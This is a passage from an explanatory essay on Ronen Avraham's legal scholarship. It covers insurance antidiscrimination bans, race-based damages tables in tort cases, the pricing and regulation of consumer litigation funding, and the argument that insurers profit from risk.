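| After 35 more leave | 25 | 100 | $920 |
| After the rest leave | 0 | 100 | $1,000 |

In the last row, the low-score drivers pay what they paid before the ban, and the high-score drivers have no coverage. Economists call this a death spiral. A market need not reach that point, because many people will pay more than their expected losses to avoid risk. Avraham acknowledged that the evidence is mixed. When Harvard University raised the price of its most generous health plan, the healthier members moved to a cheaper one, but Alma Cohen and Peter Siegelman found in a review that the strength of the effect varies a great deal between markets. Nearly every state requires drivers to have liability insurance, so high-score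 drivers cannot simply drop it.

### Did the bans cost lives?

The remaining drawback of a ban is that it can change behavior. If people with low credit scores are also riskier drivers, cheaper insurance might put more of them on the road. In the 2018 chapter, Avraham cited a 2016 version of a study he had done with Cohen and Ity Shurtz. It found that deaths rose by about 3 percent in states that banned the use of credit scores, which he extrapolated to about a thousand deaths a year nationwide. He asked whether such a ban could be just, though he allowed that it might be.

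The published version is much more cautious. In *Judging Insurance Antidiscrimination Law*, Avraham, Cohen and Shurtz (2019) used a federal record of fatal crashes to compare changes in traffic deaths in states that did and did not adopt bans. Their abstract gives no percentage. In it, they report a statistically insignificant increase in the first few years, call the result "suggestive only", and conclude that the bans probably did not change how people drive.

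That conclusion may go slightly too far in the other direction, since a study can fail to detect a real effect. But policymakers should give the figure of a thousand deaths little weight when deciding about credit scores. The figure was the chapter's most dramatic example of why costs matter, but the point holds without it, because a policymaker would still want to know whether a ban causes deaths.

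### How much fairness is worth

A more basic problem is that Avraham did not say how to weigh fairness against a ban's drawbacks. Suppose a ban saves each low-score driver $200 a year and leads to ten more deaths. His test requires policymakers to find out both numbers, but two of them could agree on every fact, apply the test correctly, and still reach opposite conclusions. The test is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a decision rule, which is perhaps all he intended, since he called it a "skeleton" for a theory.

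The stages are also harder to separate than they seem. Avraham counted predictive value toward fairness, but one of the main reasons to care about good predictions is that bad ones are costly. Some philosophers would not separate the stages at all. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who edited the book containing the chapter, holds that discrimination is wrong mainly because of the harm it does. On that view, if a ban leaves women worse off in the long run, this already counts against the claim that the banned practice was wrong.

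Avraham himself raised another difficulty, the question of who should pay for equality. If the government has neglected a minority neighborhood and crime there is high, home insurance will be expensive. Forbidding insurers to charge more there would pass the cost to their other customers, while a government payment to insurers would spread it among taxpayers. Avraham left the question open. He had studied a similar one as a doctoral student, whether to redistribute through private law or through taxes.

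Frees and Huang (2021) used Avraham's lists of traits and treatments in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, an article for the people who set insurance prices. They think large data sets and algorithms have made privacy and indirect discrimination more important but have not changed the fundamental issues. Avraham's comments on data-driven pricing are brief. In the 2014 survey, he and his co-authors mentioned a concern that insurers might use people's browsing histories and purchases without meaningful consent. Schwarcz later wrote more about indirect discrimination. In an abstract reprinted in Public Citizen's *Schwarcz Article on Discrimination in Insurance*, he argues that state regulators ignore the possibility that neutral-looking practices harm minorities, and even suppress the data that would reveal such harm.

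### What would the child have earned?

American courts try to compensate injured people for lost income. For an adult with a steady job, past wages are a good guide. A child has no past wages, so expert witnesses rely on statistical tables of life expectancy, years of work and average earnings. These tables are often broken down by race and sex.

The effect on an award can be large. Briggs (2026), in *Race-Conscious Damages Calculations After SFFA*, describes a 2004 federal case in Utah in which the court had to set restitution for the killings of a Native American man and a Native American girl. The expert multiplied the man's estimated lost income by 0.58 and the girl's by 0.77, the ratios of Native American men's and women's average earnings to those of white men and women. He had done thousands of such calculations, but nobody had asked him for a race-neutral one in a wrongful death case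 until this court did. Both amounts rose when he made the race-neutral calculation.

In *Torts and Discrimination* (2017), Avraham and Kimberly Yuracko, a law professor at Northwestern, argued that the tables also give companies a reason to put some people at greater risk. Suppose a delivery company can send its trucks through either of two neighborhoods, with the same 1 percent chance of killing a child in a given year. If damages would be $1 million in the white neighborhood and $580,000 in the minority neighborhood, the expected cost is $10,000 a year on the first route and $5,800 on the second. The company therefore saves $4,200 a year by sending its trucks through the minority neighborhood.

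If a court measures a life by its expected earnings, it is cheaper to endanger people who earn less. In an earlier draft, *Is Race and Sex Based Targeting Efficient* (2015), Avraham wrote that such targeting is efficient under traditional law and economics, his own field, and that its scholars were probably embarrassed to admit it.

It is unclear how often companies act this way. Ellen Bublick, who reviewed the 2017 article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, thought that Avraham and Yuracko had not fully developed the evidence for their empirical claims. Avraham and Yuracko noted that insurers' rating formulas do not distinguish by race or sex. An insured company would presumably not get a lower premium for moving its trucks, so the incentive should be strongest for companies that pay damages themselves.

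Avraham and Yuracko wanted courts to stop using separate tables immediately. They pointed to Israel, where courts do not vary a child's projected earnings by race, sex, origin or religion. Avraham said in the University of Texas School of Law's *Does Race Influence Tort Damages?* (2016) that he hoped his work would help convince American courts and legislatures to do the same for injured children. One possible replacement, a blended table, raises awards for women but lowers them for men. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, avoided lowering men's awards by using men's working-life figures for everyone.

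### The constitutional argument

Bublick also thought the 2017 article should have set out a constitutional argument that a judge could use. *Valuing Black Lives* (Yuracko and Avraham 2018) provides one. It opens with the case of a baby in Brooklyn who suffered brain damage from lead paint. Experts for both sides lowered their estimates of his future earnings because he was Hispanic. Judge Jack Weinstein refused to allow this in 2015, as he had refused a race-based life expectancy in 2008. Yuracko and Avraham admired his rulings but found the reasoning too brief to persuade other courts.

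The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection prevents government from treating people differently by race except in rare circumstances. To apply it to tort damages, Yuracko and Avraham first had to show that a race-based table is a racial classification. They compared the table to a racial profile, since both use a person's group to predict what he will do. Two boys with the same injury get different amounts because of their race.

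Yuracko and Avraham also had to show that the government is responsible, because equal protection does not bind private parties. This was harder because private parties usually hire the experts, and the tables reflect wages that private employers pay. They relied on *Shelley v. Kraemer*, a 1948 case in which the Supreme Court held that state courts could not enforce private agreements to keep Black people from living in certain homes, and worked through four readings of varying breadth. Sonja Starr has since offered a simpler answer, which Briggs adopts. She argues that the judge or jury in a damages case sets the award by race, whereas the court in *Shelley* enforced private owners' choice to discriminate. Her argument seems safer because it doesn't depend on how far *Shelley* reaches.

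The last step is strict scrutiny, the test that courts apply to racial classifications. The government must have a compelling reason for using race and must use it no more than that reason requires. Yuracko and Avraham concluded that the tables fail this test.

The best defense of race-based earnings tables is that they are accurate. Damages should restore what the victim lost, and if employers discriminate, a minority child probably would have earned less. The federal government argued this in the Utah case. Yuracko and Avraham objected that the tables turn past discrimination into a prediction about the future. Their objection is strong when the victim is a baby, who might have worked until the 2070s in a very different labor market. It is weaker for a man of fifty, but his own wages are a better guide than any table. Defenders can also argue that race is only one factor among many, that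 courts have used such tables for over a century, and that nobody intends harm.

Briggs argues that the Supreme Court undercut all of these defenses in 2023, when it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Defenders of those programs had also argued that race still shapes people's lives. The Court answered that a university may not use race as a stereotype or count it against an applicant. A table that multiplies a child's lost earnings by 0.58 seems to do both. Still, the case concerned competition for a limited number of college places, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to damages.

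California and Oregon now prohibit the use of race in setting damages, but several bills introduced between 2016 and 2023 to do the same in federal courts failed to become law. Colorado still requires courts to accept race-based life expectancy tables as evidence.

Yuracko and Avraham acknowledged that even a complete ban on the tables would leave much of the gap in place. Courts would still award more for injuries to people who could expect to earn more, so the delivery company would still have a reason to prefer poor neighborhoods. In a favorable Jotwell review, Jennifer Wriggins pointed out that someone whose schooling and career had suffered from racism would still receive less for lost wages, and that the article offered no solution.

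Yuracko and Avraham thought their argument would probably defeat sex-based tables as well, although courts apply a somewhat looser test to sex. They added that it might threaten state laws that let private insurers use such tables. Such laws would include the life insurance rules that nearly every state adopted after 1983. Under the test in Avraham's insurance chapter, a policymaker could not decide that those rules were unjust without first asking how many men or women would drop their coverage. The constitutional argument leaves much less room for that question.

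## Litigation funding, court procedure and insurers' incentives

An injured person may need money long before a case ends and damages are paid. Someone who can't work after a car crash still has to pay rent, and an insurer that knows this can make a low offer and wait. Some American companies offer such people cash advances. This is a form of litigation funding, in which an outside party advances money to a litigant and usually gets it back only if the case brings in money.

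Funders also back businesses. This commercial funding mostly pays for lawyers, and the funder takes a share of the winnings or a multiple of what it invested. Consumer funding goes to injured people, and the funder charges a fee that resembles interest. Avraham has mainly studied consumer funding, whose clients have seldom been involved in a lawsuit before.

### How a $1,000 advance grows

The client usually has a lawyer before she applies for funding. The funder collects information about the accident, her injuries and the defendant's insurance, and estimates what the case is worth. If it approves the application, she signs a contract and receives the money. When the case settles, her lawyer pays the funder out of the proceeds. Because she owes nothing if she loses, most states do not apply their consumer credit laws to these advances, so funders can charge more than ordinary lenders.

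Suppose she takes $1,000 at 3 percent a month and her case settles after 14 months. She might expect to owe $1,420, but common contract terms raise the amount:

| Terms | Amount owed after 14 months |
|---|---|
| Simple interest at 3 percent a month | $1,420 |
| With monthly compounding | $1,513 |
| With six-month "buckets" as well | $1,702 |
| With a $125 fee as well | $1,915 |

Compounding means that the funder charges interest on earlier interest. With six-month buckets, the funder charges interest in whole six-month blocks, so a client who pays after 14 months owes interest for 18. The $125 is a fee for processing her application. She never receives it, but the funder adds it to the advance and charges interest on it. The total charge is $915, the same as simple interest of about 6.5 percent a month.

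If she settles for $36,000, her lawyer might take a third and her medical creditors $5,000. After paying the funder, she would keep $17,085.

### What clients actually paid

Avraham and Sebok (2018), in *An Empirical Investigation of Third Party Consumer Litigation Funding*, examined contracts with terms like these. The final version appeared in 2019. Earlier writers had quoted costs anywhere from 24 to 425 percent a year, mostly from anecdotes. Avraham and Anthony Sebok, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law in New York, obtained the records of one of the largest consumer funders in the United States. After removing unsuitable records, they had 191,144 requests for money in 111,982 cases. About 59 percent of the cases involved car accidents. (Sebok was also an ethics consultant to Burford Capital, a large commercial funder, as the article disclosed.)

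The funder turned down about half of the cases. In the 38,318 cases that were funded and finished, the median advance was $2,250. Clients owed a median of $4,849 when their cases ended, but the median payment was $3,380, which is 50 percent more than the median advance. Avraham and Sebok converted this return, over a median of 14 months, to 44 percent a year.

Most clients paid less than they owed. In 10 percent of the finished cases they paid nothing, and in another 2 percent the funder got back no more than its advance. In 49 percent, the funder made a profit but accepted less than the contract entitled it to, a reduction known in the industry as a haircut. In the remaining 39 percent, clients paid the full amount or more.

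The 44 percent figure is a good estimate of what the funder earned, but it understates the price for clients who win because it includes those who paid nothing. Clients who paid in full paid 55 percent more than they had received. Those who got a reduction still paid 66 percent more than they had received, because their original contracts had been much more expensive.

Avraham and Sebok also found that the funder advanced only about 7 percent of what it thought a case was worth. They took this as evidence against the common complaint that funding leaves clients with almost nothing. But the funder did not record settlements, so its files do not show how much clients kept. Avraham and Sebok described one New York case in which a man who had received $27,000 from two funders settled for $150,000 and was left with $111. The funders had claimed $98,415.

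A client's price also depended on her lawyer. The two law firms that each brought the funder more than 1,000 cases got their clients a median rate of 2.5 percent a month, compared with 3.2 percent for clients of other firms that had brought more than one case. Clients of the two firms also paid lower fees and were more likely to get a reduction at the end.

### Clearer prices or lower ones?

Avraham and Sebok proposed banning the terms that hide the price of funding: compounding, buckets, minimum interest periods and fees that accrue interest. They found no good economic reason for the buckets, which work like penalties for paying early. They took no position on whether states should limit what funders charge.

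Avraham and Sebok also wanted lawyers to owe clients a greater duty when negotiating with funders. The New York court had held that the man's lawyer had no duty to protect him from his funders, although the lawyer had negotiated a $2,500 reduction. Avraham and Sebok pointed out that a lawyer who sends many clients to the same funder may have a conflict of interest, because pressing hard for one client could use up goodwill the lawyer needs for the next.

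Avraham and Sebok extended this work with Lynn Baker, a law professor at Texas, in *The MDL Revolution and Consumer Legal Funding* (2021). They studied people with claims in multidistrict litigation, where one federal judge handles many similar lawsuits together, such as those over a defective drug. The funder gave these people larger advances and better terms than it gave car accident victims. Avraham, Baker and Sebok recommended increasing competition rather than restricting the cost or availability of funding. Their proposals included simpler and more consistent disclosure and letting lawyers give their own clients financial help, which most states' professional rules prohibit.

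In *The Mysterious Market for Post-Settlement Litigant Finance*, Avraham, Baker and Sebok reached a different conclusion about advances to people who have settled and are waiting for their money. More than a thousand former football players reportedly took such advances during the National Football League's concussion litigation. The study found that the funder offered these clients better terms than it offered before settlement, but not nearly good enough to reflect its risk, which had almost disappeared. They recommended regulating these advances like ordinary consumer credit. This is consistent with their other proposals, since the main justification for a high price is the chance that the client will lose and pay nothing.

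Regulation does not always have the intended effect. In *The Whac-A-Mole Game* (Avraham, Sebok and Shepherd 2024), they combined over 105,000 funding agreements from 2000 to 2020 with a record of state laws and court decisions. Limits on interest rates were associated with less funding. When a state banned compounding, the funder raised its monthly rate, though not by enough to make up for everything it had lost. (Avraham had suspected injury lawyers of adapting to tort reform in a similar way.)

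The 2018 proposal, which included a ban on compounding, could still achieve its aim of making prices visible. If the funder in the example above had to replace all its extra terms with a simple rate of 6.5 percent a month, the client would pay the same amount, but she could see what she was agreeing to and compare it with another offer.

The law has changed quickly since these studies. Insurance Journal's *One Battle After Another* (2026) reports that 20 states now regulate litigation funding, 13 of them through laws passed in the last two years. Much of the dispute concerns commercial funding. North Carolina banned it in June 2026, at least when the money pays for legal fees and costs.

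New York's consumer litigation funding law took effect that same month. It requires contracts to be in plain language and to disclose the main financial terms (Fuchs, *NY Consumer Litigation Funding Act*, 2026). Avraham and his co-authors wanted similar requirements. The law also limits a funding company to 25 percent of the gross recovery (Lewis Brisbois, *Groundbreaking New York Law Regulates Third-Party Litigation Funding for the First Time*, 2026). Avraham and his co-authors had not proposed such a limit, and the article on mass litigation argued against restricting cost.

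New York's limit would rarely affect small advances. On a $36,000 settlement it allows the funder $9,000, far more than the $1,915 in the example. On the $150,000 settlement that left a man with $111, it would have allowed $37,500 if one company had made both advances. The limit protects clients from the worst outcomes, mostly without changing ordinary prices, and seems less likely to drive funders away than a low limit on interest rates. At least one funder left Tennessee when a low interest rate limit took effect there in 2014.

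Ohio has gone further on disclosure. Funders' agreements with consumers must reach the state attorney general within 14 days after a case ends, and the attorney general then publishes them with some details removed, according to Reed Smith's *Beyond Mere Disclosure Ohio Regulates Third Party Litigation Funding*. The published agreements could help researchers check whether the one company that opened its files to Avraham is typical.

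### What funding could tell a court

In *Third-Party Litigation Funding – A Signaling Model* (2014), Avraham and Abraham Wickelgren, a colleague at Texas, explored the idea that a funder rejecting half of its applicants may know something about which cases are strong. In a second article in 2018, they analyzed what happens when courts admit funding as evidence.

A court might learn about the strength of a case from a funder's decision to back it or turn it down. Suppose that 100 plaintiffs apply for funding and half have strong cases. The funder investigates and backs 40 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones. A judge who knows nothing else about a case should think it has a 50 percent chance of being strong. She should raise that to 80 percent if she learns that the funder backed it, because 40 of the 50 funded cases are strong, and lower it to 20 percent if she learns that the funder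 turned it down.

A funder's decision to back a case helps the judge only if the funder knows something the judge does not. If both have read the same police report, a judge who treats the funding as further evidence counts the report twice. A lack of funding also means little if the plaintiff never applied, perhaps because she had savings. And if judges start to trust funded cases more, a funder can profit from backing a weak case to make it look strong. Funding remains useful evidence only while weak cases are likely enough to lose to make backing them a bad investment.

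The terms of a funding contract might be better evidence of a case's strength than the decision to fund it, since a funder that doubts a case should charge more. In the consumer data, however, clients of the two busiest law firms paid less, so a judge could mistake a law firm's bargaining power for a strong case. Avraham and Sebok also could not tell whether the funder approved cases because they were stronger or for unrelated reasons.

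Letting the defendant see the contract also has a drawback, because it may reveal how long the plaintiff can afford to keep litigating. Kansas deals with this by having a judge review the contract privately. A federal rules committee set up a group in October 2024 to study whether all federal courts should require disclosure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disclosure Tide Is Turning for Third-Party Litigation Funding*. Disclosure alone would not settle whether a judge or jury may use the contract to decide who should win.

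### Costs that litigants impose on others

Avraham and William Hubbard, a law professor at the University of Chicago, developed a broader theory of court procedure in articles from 2020 and 2022. The theory starts from externalities, the effects of a party's conduct on others, good or bad, that the party does not take into account. For example, a company that demands a million documents makes its opponent pay to find them. A lawyer who files a very long brief takes up the judge's time. A secret settlement may keep other customers from learning that a product is dangerous.

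The best remedy depends on who bears the cost of a request for documents. If only the opponent does, the two sides may be able to strike a deal, or the court can make the requesting party pay. But the two sides have little reason to protect the judge or the public when they bargain, so costs to the judge or the public call for limits or charges that the parties cannot waive.

One of the theory's more unusual applications is a market in which opposing sides in a Supreme Court case can buy and sell part of the word limits for their briefs. Suppose each side may file 13,000 words. One side has a complicated argument and would pay for 2,000 more, while the other can make its case in 11,000. If they can trade, both are better off and the justices still read 26,000 words. Governments use the same method when they limit total pollution and let factories trade permits. The obvious drawback in court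 is that a rich litigant could buy words that a poor one needs but cannot afford to keep.

### Do insurers want a safer world?

In *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), Avraham and Ariel Porat, his colleague at Tel Aviv University, argue that insurers often do not want fewer accidents, even though they pay for many of the losses at issue in lawsuits.

An insurer can reduce what it pays by persuading a restaurant to install sprinklers, which make fires less damaging, or by putting an exclusion in the small print, which leaves the restaurant to bear the loss. Avraham and Porat call the second method loss shifting. An exclusion might make the owner more careful, but only if she knows about it before the fire.

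Their other examples are less obvious. A driver with a dashboard camera can produce the video when the other driver caused the crash and say the camera was broken when she caused it. Her insurer pays less, but nobody drives more safely. Similarly, many states do not let patients use a doctor's apology as evidence, and insurance executives have helped run a campaign that promotes apologies. Patients who receive an apology tend to settle for less, while doctors may have less reason to avoid future mistakes.

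This part of the argument is fairly convincing, because it assumes only that each insurer tries to save money. The examples vary in strength. Avraham and Porat acknowledge that most American insurers give no discount for a dashboard camera, which suggests that the cameras save insurers little.

Avraham and Porat also make the more ambitious claim that insurers as a group benefit from danger, since nobody would buy fire insurance if there were no fires. A single insurer still gains when its own customers have fewer fires, so insurers would have to act together to keep risks high. Avraham and Porat think insurers can do this because the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts much of the industry from antitrust law, and because insurers influence the state officials who regulate them. Of 271 state insurance commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018, 38 percent later worked in the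 industry.

Kidnap insurance is one of Avraham and Porat's main examples. It pays ransoms, which encourages more kidnapping, which makes more people want the insurance. They see the same cycle in insurance against ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays, and note that few of these policies require customers to improve their security. Italy had 653 kidnappings between 1969 and 1991, about 30 a year. After the country banned ransom payments in 1991, it had 38 in seven years, about five a year. Avraham and Porat do not treat this as proof that the ban caused the decline, and the ban covered all ransoms, whether or not an insurer paid them.

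They also argue that insurers resist safer technology. In 2018, General Motors asked federal regulators for permission to put fully self-driving cars on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, objected that the cars should have features such as high-beam headlights, even though they navigate by radar and laser sensors. If such cars prevented most crashes, car insurers would lose much of their business. But a safety group might have sincere doubts about the technology, and insurers may charge more for a car because they do not yet know what it will cost them.

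Their account of airbags fits the theory even less well. Insurers took their fight for automatic protection in cars to the Supreme Court and won. Avraham and Porat reply that insurers cared more about airbags than seat belts, partly because a car with a deployed airbag was usually a total loss, which is easier to predict than an injury. Even so, the insurers' campaign made cars safer.

Another example conflicts somewhat with Avraham's earlier work. Health insurers opposed a federal law against genetic discrimination, saying that healthy people would leave the market. Avraham and Porat consider this fear unfounded, because people rarely drop health insurance when its price rises. In his two-stage test for insurance discrimination, Avraham had treated the loss of healthy customers as a serious possible drawback of a ban. Both views can be right if they apply to different types of insurance,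 but then the insurers' objection may have been an honest mistake, as Avraham and Porat concede.

They think caps on malpractice damages combine both problems. Caps shift losses to patients and may make doctors less careful, which could raise the long-term demand for insurance. After Texas adopted a cap in 2003, the ratio of malpractice insurers' premiums to their payouts rose from 4.4 to 24.9, and hospitals made more avoidable errors. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, who reported these figures, offered a simpler explanation of why insurers lobby for caps. Payouts fall at once while premiums fall slowly, so insurers profit in the meantime even if doctors remain just as careful.

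Omri Ben-Shahar and Avraham's longtime co-author Kyle Logue made the best-known case for the other side in 2012, when they argued that insurers often act like private regulators. Insurers inspect buildings, give discounts for safety devices and check that companies handling dangerous chemicals follow the rules, sometimes demanding more than the government does. Tom Baker and Charles Silver have made a similar argument about malpractice insurers and patient safety. Even in kidnap insurance, Anja Shortland found that insurers coordinate to keep ransoms from rising too high.

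Avraham and Porat answer that many of Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples show what insurers could do to prevent losses, but not that losses fell. The criticism is fair and has some support from Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who concluded in 2022 that insurers often fail to reduce risk. But Avraham and Porat's own larger claim fares worse by the same standard. They show that insurers have a motive to keep risks high and some means of acting together, but nearly every example has another plausible explanation. They also say at the outset that it is not for them to judge whether insurers raise risks intentionally, but later write as if some do.

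A better test would compare insurers with different motives. Mutual insurers belong to their customers, so they have less reason to want a dangerous world. Avraham and Porat cite research suggesting that they put more effort into prevention. If mutual insurers also supported safety technology that other insurers opposed, the larger claim would be much stronger.

Avraham and Porat mainly propose repealing insurers' antitrust exemption, which Congress had already removed for health insurers in early 2021. Repeal would make it harder for insurers to fix prices or agree on worse coverage. It would do less to stop insurers from lobbying the government together, which worries Avraham and Porat most, because American antitrust law generally allows competitors to do this.
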